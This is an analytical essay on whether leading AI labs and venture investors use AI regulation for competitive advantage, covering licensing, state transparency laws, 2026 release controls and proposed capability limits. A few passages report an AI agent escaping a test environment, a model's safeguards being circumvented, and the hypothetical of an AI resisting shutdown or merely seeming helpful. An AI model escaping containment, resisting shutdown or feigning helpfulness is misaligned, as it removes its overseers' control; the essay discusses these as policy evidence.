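A lab might do better with rules on particular uses of AI than with a licensing regime. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, built a mathematical model in which one company develops a base model and another adapts it for a particular use. In their model, when the law sets the minimum investment in safety badly, the first company can leave the safety work to the second, and overall safety may fall. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had pushed for rules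 on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that compliance costs discourage users from adopting AI, so the burden also falls on the developer.

### Delay and refusal

A licensing agency that can keep a startup out of the market can also block a leading lab's next model. This risk is the weakest point in the theory that labs want licensing, and US controls on model releases made it concrete in 2026. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a 2% chance of refusal is an expected loss of $20 million, as much as the yearly compliance bill, not counting lost sales.

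How much a leading lab gains from licensing depends partly on whether the government licenses the company or each model. The 2023 white paper on frontier regulation by academics and lab employees mentions both options. A company license suits an established lab much better, because the lab waits for approval once and then releases models as it likes, while a newcomer has to wait before its first sale. With a license for each model, the established lab needs new approval for every release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for licensing in 2023, but how much OpenAI stood to gain depended partly on the type of license.

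Delay would still hurt a startup more than a lab in one respect, because the lab could sell its older models in the meantime. If a long wait put enough competitors out of business, the lab might recover what it lost to the delay. That would require a slow agency, a broad license, and competitors who would otherwise have taken a lot of the lab's business.

### What researchers have found about capture in AI

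If labs were using regulation mainly to keep competitors out, people who follow AI policy closely should have noticed. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what outcomes the industry wanted and how it tried to get them, and two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

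Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, two of them with the think tank experts who doubted it was happening. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point. When describing how companies exert influence, they mentioned setting the policy agenda in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. One congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

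The sample is small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. The study records what informed outsiders feared before any major US licensing law existed, and outsiders may not know what a lab says privately about its competitors. Still, the findings are some evidence against the claim that the industry's main political goal is to create barriers to entry.

A larger study offers similar evidence, though it is weaker than the numbers make it look. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The two most common justifications in the articles were arguments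 for less regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped partly on 44 and not at all on 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection and 3% of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

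The list also makes it hard to find cases of capture in which a company asks for strict rules in order to exclude others. It includes standard-setting by dominant companies but has no entry for this tactic. A lab that lobbied for licensing would appear under lobbying, along with a lab that lobbied against it. The 249 instances are decent evidence that journalists report many attempts to weaken or avoid regulation, but little evidence of how often labs try to strengthen it for gain.

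Metcalf takes the older worry more seriously in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*. He warns that safety regulation has enormous potential for capture, meaning that powerful organizations may use it to enrich themselves unjustly, and he explores the harms that could follow. He argues about what could happen and does not count cases. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes how companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases to influence what regulators pay attention to, so that safety work itself becomes a way to avoid stricter rules. The two positions are compatible, because a company could seek a strict license where it expects to pass easily and resist every other rule.

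### What the supporters of licensing propose

"Frontier AI Regulation," a 2023 white paper that supports such regulation, concedes that it can give incumbents more power, even when the regulator has enough expertise, and says that policymakers should actively work to prevent this. It recommends licensing only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. It also suggests subsidies and other support so that smaller organizations can afford to comply.

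Other proposals deal with the agency itself. The white paper recommends that a wide range of interest groups take part in writing the rules, with independent experts and regular reviews. It also recommends making officials wait before joining companies they used to regulate, and rotating staff between roles. Wei and colleagues call for more technical expertise in government and independent funding for people who work on AI policy. These would be hard to achieve. One of their interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry, and expected officials to move into company jobs once AI was regulated.

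Funding for small developers is the easiest of these safeguards to check against the example. If the government paid $18 million of each startup's $20 million bill, the startup's cost would fall from 50% of revenue to 5%. This would cost the government $90 million a year for all five startups. They would probably stay open, and the lab would then miss out on the $30 million it would have gained if they had closed.

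## What the leading labs have asked governments for, and what they got

The leading labs have mostly neither kept asking for licensing nor resisted exemptions for small developers. They would have done both if they wanted licensing in order to burden their competitors. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, argued against government approval of new models in 2025, and called for binding safety rules without licensing in 2026. When the US government started controlling releases that summer, OpenAI's chief executive called it bad news.

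### The license Sam Altman proposed

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His prepared proposal, a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), was slightly weaker because developers who only have to register don't have to wait for approval.

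Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

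He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be an amount of computing power, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to leave startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold largely alone. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he told Senator Peter Welch, and he warned against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and not for what models could do at the time.

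A license on these terms would have done little to exclude OpenAI's competitors. It would not have covered existing models or the startups that compliance costs could ruin. In the earlier worked example, the lab lost money when such startups were exempt.

The testimony can also be read as self-interested. Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law, so OpenAI risked very little by asking for one, and the request made it look responsible. A compute threshold could still have subjected a well-financed newcomer to licensing. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers because there would be fewer to watch. That view suited OpenAI, which was one of those companies. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the case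 for a personal motive, but the company could still have had one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that regulators might burden everyone so heavily that "only the big players can do it". Marcus still supported a safety review before wide release, modeled on the approval of new drugs. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

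Other large companies were divided. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, published a policy blueprint the same month that endorsed licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that run them. Because Microsoft owns many data centers, requiring licenses for them might have helped it more directly than requiring licenses for models would have helped OpenAI. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it would rather have existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

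### OpenAI changes its request

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed that labs voluntarily work with the federal government on security and testing in return for relief from state AI laws through federal preemption. The proposal would have placed few binding duties on the labs.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8 for a hearing about competition with China. According to Fortune (2025), the lawmakers were mostly friendly, and Altman stressed that regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down". He also told them that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead, and that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules.

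OpenAI's annualized revenue grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, so a delay of the same length would have cost it far more by the second hearing. A company following its financial interest might well have stopped supporting licensing for that reason. But Altman had already listed falling behind China among the perils of regulation in 2023, and the new administration had no interest in licensing anyway. And if self-interest explains OpenAI's request for licensing and its later opposition equally well, neither position is much evidence for the self-interest theory.

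OpenAI's position changed again in 2026. In June, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), supported an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them down when necessary. In September, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to spare startups, small developers and most open-weight models.

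Lehane's list amounts to binding standards without a license or other prior approval, a combination that the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation treated as a separate option. He had also shifted on preemption. Until Congress acts, he wants states to pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt for the whole country, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He endorsed four more California bills, including one on qualified safety assessors and one on the independence of AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

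Critics doubt that OpenAI's money supports the policies it proposes. When the company published an earlier set of proposals in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the ideas on auditing and incident reporting were good. But he also pointed to the ties between OpenAI executives and Leading the Future, a political committee that favors the industry.

### Transparency laws with an exemption

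California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are better tests than a hearing because legislators passed them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise alarms. The full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is much the same, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

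Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. That summer it had published its own proposal for a national transparency law, which also exempted smaller developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering because it came with no national standard. Anthropic was therefore open to preemption if a federal law replaced the state laws, while OpenAI at the time was offering voluntary cooperation.

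Anthropic could not have expected SB 53 to drive startups out of the market, since the law exempts them. It may have expected the law to burden its larger competitors. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little new work from it, while a competitor without a plan would have to write one and follow it. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei and colleagues. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, some of which presumably prefer a supplier known for caution. These commercial advantages are real but small, and a company that simply believed in transparency would have endorsed the same bill.

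Lehane writes that OpenAI "has supported" both laws, but OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed, though it spoke well of it afterward. In August 2025, while the bill was pending, OpenAI asked Newsom in a letter to have California treat a developer as compliant if it had made equivalent commitments to federal or European authorities. Meta also lobbied on the bill and was more positive once it was law.

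The open opposition came largely from trade associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, whose members include large technology companies. They warned about conflicting state rules and objected that the bill selected developers by size when a smaller company's model might be just as dangerous. If legislators had accepted the second objection, they would have extended the law to startups, which an incumbent seeking protection should want, according to the theory of raising rivals' costs. But the objection is also useful to anyone who wants the bill to fail, because a bill that covers startups has more opponents. The associations' letters don't show which purpose they had in mind.

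In July 2025, these companies had to decide whether to sign a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and duties that went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. Size alone would not have predicted these choices. Meta was then the most prominent American developer of open-weight models, so its refusal fits the earlier point that a rich open-weight developer can lose more from safety duties than a small closed one.

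### Release controls in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading labs joined them later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The testing was voluntary and gave the government no power to stop a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the administration began to seek more control.

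President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release, as De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. One clause ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the legal journal Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement by executive order without a supporting statute.

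Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on July 1.

Export law normally governs goods and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners inside it. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review blog calls it "a strained fit" for a chatbot, partly because a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them. The government could have put the models on its control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

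On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and promised a general release as soon as possible. The government agreed to one on July 8. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any court or legislature that could check a president's decision.

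The controls immediately cost both labs sales. If Anthropic's two models had brought in a tenth of its $47 billion in annualized revenue, nineteen days without them would have cost it about $245 million, minus whatever customers spent on its older models in the meantime. On the same assumption, twelve days of limited release would have cost OpenAI, which had $20 billion in annual revenue, about $66 million. The one-tenth share is a guess in both cases, but even with a much smaller share, each lab's loss would exceed the $20 million yearly compliance bill in the earlier example. The labs gained nothing to offset these losses, because the controls did not remove any startup whose customers they could have taken over.

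The damage did not last. Anthropic still went public in November, and its new shareholders evidently thought they could live with the risk.

Such controls could benefit a competitor of the lab they restrict. For two weeks, OpenAI's best models were available while Anthropic's were not. Under a discretionary system, business moves from one leading lab to another depending on whom officials restrict and when, whereas in the usual account of licensing, established firms benefit together at the expense of newcomers. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, while OpenAI had signed a contract with it. Conner raises the possibility that a president could hold up one company's model and approve a competitor's in which his family had invested.

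Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary and reports that it apparently followed a warning from Amazon that users could get around the model's safeguards. The warning seems at least as likely to have been an honest security report as an attempt to use the regulator against a competitor. Amazon develops its own models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose money from the withdrawal.

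Chinese developers may have benefited more than any American company. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, warned that the limits could help them win sales of competing models abroad. Foreign customers who had just seen an American model become unavailable overnight had a new reason to prefer one they could download.

Venture investors were exposed mainly through their startups' suppliers. A startup that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model for nearly three weeks, even though no rule applied to the startup itself and spending on compliance could not have helped. Startups using open-weight models were unaffected. The episode gave investors a reason to dislike licensing of the largest models, even where every company they back is exempt, and to want open-weight alternatives.

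By the end of June some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A lab can plan around a written rule with known tests and a deadline. OpenAI called for mandatory national standards two months after the government cleared GPT-5.6. Lehane attributes the call to the models' growing abilities, but the company probably also wanted predictable rules.

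### Limits on how capable AI may become

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

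The yardstick they favor is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Let p be the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's figures eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that labs could use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

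Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. Much of a model's skill at writing code or solving scientific problems comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. A limit on loss would miss that skill, be easy to game, and push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

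A limit on loss would hurt a lab whose advantage lies in the first stage of training and favor one that is better at the second, so either company might have a commercial reason to prefer the measure that leaves it more room. Whether Kaplan's objections and Pachocki's case for the loss measure are sound doesn't depend on which lab they help.

With any measure, the first lab to reach a limit would have to stop while the others caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic are near the front, and much of what they sell is access to models better than anyone else's, so they would lose something in this respect. Anthropic also has huge infrastructure commitments to pay for. It could still use data centers to serve customers if it could not train a more capable model in them, but earning back the money would be harder.

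A limit could also save the labs money. Suppose two labs each plan to spend $10 billion on a larger model, mainly because each fears losing customers to the other. If both wait, each keeps its $10 billion and roughly the same customers. But those customers go without the better model, which is why competition authorities tend to scrutinize agreements among rivals to hold back products. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the November proposal, itself argues that competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

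Altman and Brockman say shared rules are needed so that cautious labs do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost", and would naturally want its competitors to be held back too next time. This could be described as raising rivals' costs, but a lab would also want shared rules if it sincerely thought pauses were necessary and could not pause alone without falling too far behind.

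Open-weight developers could be the main losers. They would gain at first, because they could catch up while the leading labs waited. But Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and open-weight developers often can't monitor theirs. If governments turned the proposal into law, open-weight models might have to stay below that threshold while the leading labs moved past it. The safety argument for treating open-weight models differently is serious, but the leading labs would also benefit from that treatment.

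How much anyone would gain or lose depends on terms that do not exist yet. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The two companies' only sacrifice so far has been to publish their loss figures, which, Pachocki concedes, gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

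## The investors' case against AI regulation

Investors who oppose AI regulation make two independent arguments. One is that people exaggerate the danger, so rules would have little to prevent. The other is that established companies will use the rules against their competitors, whatever the rules were meant to do. Marc Andreessen makes both arguments repeatedly in his writing. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and later started the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz.

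### Andreessen's two texts of 2023

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing regime, Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, rejected four of five common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, wreck society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but thought existing criminal law and AI-based defenses could handle them. He believed the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI.

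Andreessen's plan would let big AI companies and startups build as fast as they can, and would put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI. Startups would get no government help. The only limit on the big companies, which he calls "jewels of modern capitalism", is that they may not obtain government protection from competition. He objects to their influence over regulators but not to their size.

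In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) embraced accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argued that everything good depends on growth, and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. He wrote that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Among these ideas he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, under which a new technology's makers must show that it is safe. He also listed regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels.

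In the manifesto's most quoted passage, Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". A columnist at Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI might end. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a rule delays it by a year, so a million more people die. The rule would prevent as many deaths on average as it causes if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by 1 in 8,000. Andreessen's accusation therefore works only if the risk is extremely small or the rule does almost nothing about it. But nobody can measure a probability that small, and opponents of almost any technology could use the same arithmetic by imagining a catastrophe it might cause.

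Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by about fifty to one. But the estimate covers only the benefits of innovation. If the public also bears most of the harm when a technology goes wrong, innovators have too little reason to be careful.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

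Andreessen bases his argument about regulatory capture on a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons in public.

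The two groups do not have to conspire, or even know about each other. Yandle's theory explains why some rules attract enough support to pass and helps explain the form they take. Economists have applied it to a 1977 change in the Clean Air Act. The change in effect made new coal power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the western states. Environmentalists supported the change, as did eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, whose customers might otherwise have met the standard by switching to western suppliers. The theory does not address whether Sunday drinking or sulfur is harmful.

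Andreessen uses national Prohibition in the 1920s as his example instead of Sunday closing laws. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He adds that the bootleggers win.

| Premise | What it concerns | What would count as evidence |
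|---|---|---|
| Some supporters of AI rules sincerely fear AI | Motive | Supporters who keep their position when it costs them money |
| Other supporters want the rules because they would profit | Motive and financial interest | A gain under a particular rule, and lobbying that changes when the gain does |
| The people who profit decide what the rules contain | Influence | Changes to a bill, made at a company's request, that hurt competitors without improving safety |
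| The resulting rules create a cartel | Effect | Fewer new companies or higher prices than in similar markets without the rules |

The prediction that regulation would create a cartel doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A legislator whom nobody lobbied could ruin a dozen startups by setting a compute threshold too low. A lab might lobby for a law purely out of greed and gain nothing because the law exempts the startups it hoped to burden. Whether a bill would create a cartel depends on whom it covers and how much it costs them to comply.

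Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, as evidence of big companies' influence on regulation and its effects. He says reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. Smaller banks did leave the market after Dodd-Frank, as Peltzman noted. But some of the largest banks had grown by taking over failing competitors during the crisis, before the law passed, and their growth since then doesn't show how large they would have become without it.

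Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early investor in Uber, offered more examples in a September 2023 talk called *2,851 Miles*, after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. He quoted Stigler on industries that acquire their own regulation. He said that telecommunications companies had lobbied against city wireless networks, a market one of his own startups supplied, and that federal subsidies for electronic health records had helped the established software vendors. Gurley feared that the leading AI companies would use regulation in the same way, at the expense of open-source developers. His examples show that capture happens, but they don't show how often, because he chose cases in which incumbents won.

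For AI, the evidence on the last two premises is mixed at best. The labs did join policy discussions early, but the transparency laws that California and New York passed in 2025 exempt small developers, and the policy experts interviewed in 2024 seldom mentioned attempts to shut out competitors.

An argument that regulation will create a cartel justifies leaving AI alone only if the cartel would do more harm than the rules prevent. Andreessen says that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", but if the Baptists are right that AI could kill everyone, a cartel might be worth accepting. His case against regulation therefore depends heavily on his argument that AI does not pose that danger.

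Andreessen acknowledges that questioning people's motives isn't enough, but he still questions them at some length. He writes that people paid to study the dangers of AI are "probably" bootleggers, and that others want credit for the importance of their work or belong to something like a cult. This stretches Yandle's theory. A bootlegger profits from the rule itself, but a university researcher gets no share of the profits when a license keeps startups out of the market. The researcher may benefit from public alarm, which is a fair reason to check the work. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs objects in his notes on Andreessen's essay that one link supposedly showing people "paid to attack AI" leads to a Stanford project that found many benefits as well as some concerns.

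### Whether AI could kill people

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is math and code on computers that people own and control, and that it cannot have goals because it isn't alive. Life seems to be the wrong test, since a guided missile isn't alive either but has a target.

Andreessen's remarks about evolution suggest a better argument. Animals fight to survive because those that didn't left fewer descendants. Intelligence alone does not supply that drive. Developers and customers select AI systems for usefulness, and would presumably discard one that fought its owners. Anyone who expects software to turn hostile should explain where the hostility would come from and what observation would prove them wrong. Andreessen asked for such a test, and in 2023 many people warning about AI did not have a good one.

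Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and technology, replied that disasters can happen without anyone wanting them, as the meltdown at the Chernobyl nuclear plant did. He also argued that AI could become more powerful than any human. Andreessen can't easily deny this, since he expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach the stars. He could answer that he means tools that make people more capable and leave the power with whoever uses them, but the operators at Chernobyl lost control of their reactor, which was also a tool.

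*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, a venture firm that backs AI startups, responds with a well-known thought experiment. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, people included, into paperclips. Such a system might resist shutdown without an evolved will to live, because it makes no paperclips while it is off. This answers the evolutionary argument in principle, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such a system or that people would fail to notice the problem in time. Selection by developers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because they can only reward behavior they observe, and training may favor a system that seems helpful over one that actually is helpful.

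Patel's reply is weaker on China. He thought that much of the harm from a Chinese lead would come from neglect of alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. But an authoritarian government has strong reasons to want obedient AI, and Andreessen worries about what that government would do with it.

Altman had already partly answered Andreessen's request for a test when he suggested to the Senate checking whether a model can copy itself and escape. The escape that led OpenAI to pause work in September 2026 counts against Andreessen's assumption that people will control AI because they build and own it, and against his comparison of AI to a toaster. It was still far from an attempt to kill anyone, so it doesn't vindicate the most extreme predictions.

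### Bootleggers on the other side

Yandle's theory applies equally well to people who want to defeat a rule. Researchers who value open models and people who expect AI to cure diseases may sincerely oppose a rule, and give moral cover to investors whose companies would lose money under it. Andreessen does not discuss this possibility. Jacobs remarks that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen earns, and that Andreessen never examines his own motives in the essay.

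The Federal Trade Commission had been bringing cases against companies that made false claims about AI, and in 2024 a writer at Tech Policy Press argued that a16z opposed such enforcement because real consumer protection would hurt its portfolio. The firm plausibly has that financial interest. But the writer also claims that many venture investors would prefer autocracy to accountability, which is as careless about motives as Andreessen's own writing about his opponents.

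Bootleggers may be harder to spot when they win by stopping a law. A law's exemptions and technical requirements offer clues about who influenced it, as the scrubber rule did, but a bill that dies in committee leaves no such details to examine. Here too, effect matters more than motive. If the bill would have prevented serious harm, its defeat hurt the public even if every opponent was sincere.

Investors argue that startups have less political influence than large companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) write that incumbents can "wire the government against startup competitors", while startups have less of a presence in Washington. They promised to support politicians of either party who back startups and to oppose those who don't. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at their firm, a16z, says in the September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that many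 of the firm's companies have no general counsel or policy staff. He adds that when a handful of large companies negotiated voluntary AI commitments with the White House in 2023, no current or future startup outside that group had a say.

This is a good argument about startups but a weaker one about the firm that speaks for them. A five-person company cannot follow fifty state legislatures, but Andreessen Horowitz employs people to do so. When the manifesto came out, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would have him as a star guest at his next forum on AI. Venture firms and the founders they back also have different attitudes to risk, so they don't always want the same things.

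Colin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, says the firm is only catching up with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded work on AI risk. He says the movement has spent far more over ten years than the industry has spent on politics. But the movement's money he is counting went to think tanks and nonprofits, and only some of it is meant to change laws.

The firm has also worked with an incumbent when their interests matched. In November 2024, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft, *AI for startups* (2024), which praised open-source AI for reducing the imbalance of power between "major institutions and scrappy upstarts". Eighteen months earlier, Microsoft had endorsed licenses for the most capable models. The statement does not fit a simple division between Little Tech and Big Tech.

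### "Regulate use, not development"

The firm's main policy rule is that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts another person with a hammer, but lawmakers don't write special rules for making one. Lawmakers likewise held people responsible for how they used the basic protocols behind websites and email, rather than putting duties on the protocols themselves. He wants prosecutors to receive technical training and enforce existing fraud, consumer protection and civil rights laws against people who use AI to break them. He would accept new laws where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs, including costs to competition.

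Perault complains that people hear the rule as "do not regulate". McCune says he can't think of any area where the firm argues for no regulation at all. Perault adds that the firm's funds run in ten-year cycles, so it has no interest in a quick boom that leaves the public with scams and unsafe products. That gives the firm a real incentive to avoid harms, at least those that would damage the market within those ten years.

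The hammer is an example that suits the investors' argument. Governments regulate how companies make medicines, aircraft and explosives, largely because punishing someone afterward would come too late. The dispute is over whether AI is more like a hammer or a new drug. A rule on use also works only when a user is to blame. If a model did something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, a prosecutor might have nobody to charge.

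Someone who shares Andreessen's view of AI would sincerely favor this rule without thinking about money. If AI is a tool that does only what its users intend, the sensible rule is to punish people who misuse it. The rule would also suit a firm that owns shares in model developers, since it puts no duties on developers before they release a model. Open-weight developers would benefit most because they would find such duties hardest to meet. In December 2023, a16z led a funding round for Mistral, a French lab that publishes the weights of many of its models.

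For startups that build on other companies' models, though, the rule is less obviously in their interest, because new rules on use would affect them first. They benefit mainly if "regulating use" means enforcing laws that already apply to them. If the firm supported a strict new rule on use that would burden its own companies, or opposed every such rule proposed, that would therefore be evidence about its sincerity.

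In a conversation that a16z published about how to define an AI startup, Perault objects to thresholds based on computing power or training cost and prefers ones based on a company's market presence. His colleague Guido Appenzeller calls a fixed threshold a "time bomb", presumably because it would eventually cover smaller firms, an objection that Ball, who has no venture fund to protect, also raised. But a threshold based on market presence, like one based on revenue, would exempt a well-financed startup that trains a frontier model before it has many customers, and a venture fund might well own such a company.

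An exemption for startups does not satisfy a16z. When people assure Perault that a bill applies to only three or five companies, he answers that the firm wants many companies competing at the frontier. This position makes sense for a venture fund, because the rare company that earns most of the fund's profits is also the one that would outgrow an exemption.

In another a16z discussion, the firm's lawyers and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argue that Congress, rather than the states, should make any rules on model development, because a state that did so would in effect regulate the whole country. The concern about conflicting state laws is reasonable. But if Congress passes nothing, this division leaves developers without rules, as "regulate use" would.

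### Investors who disagree

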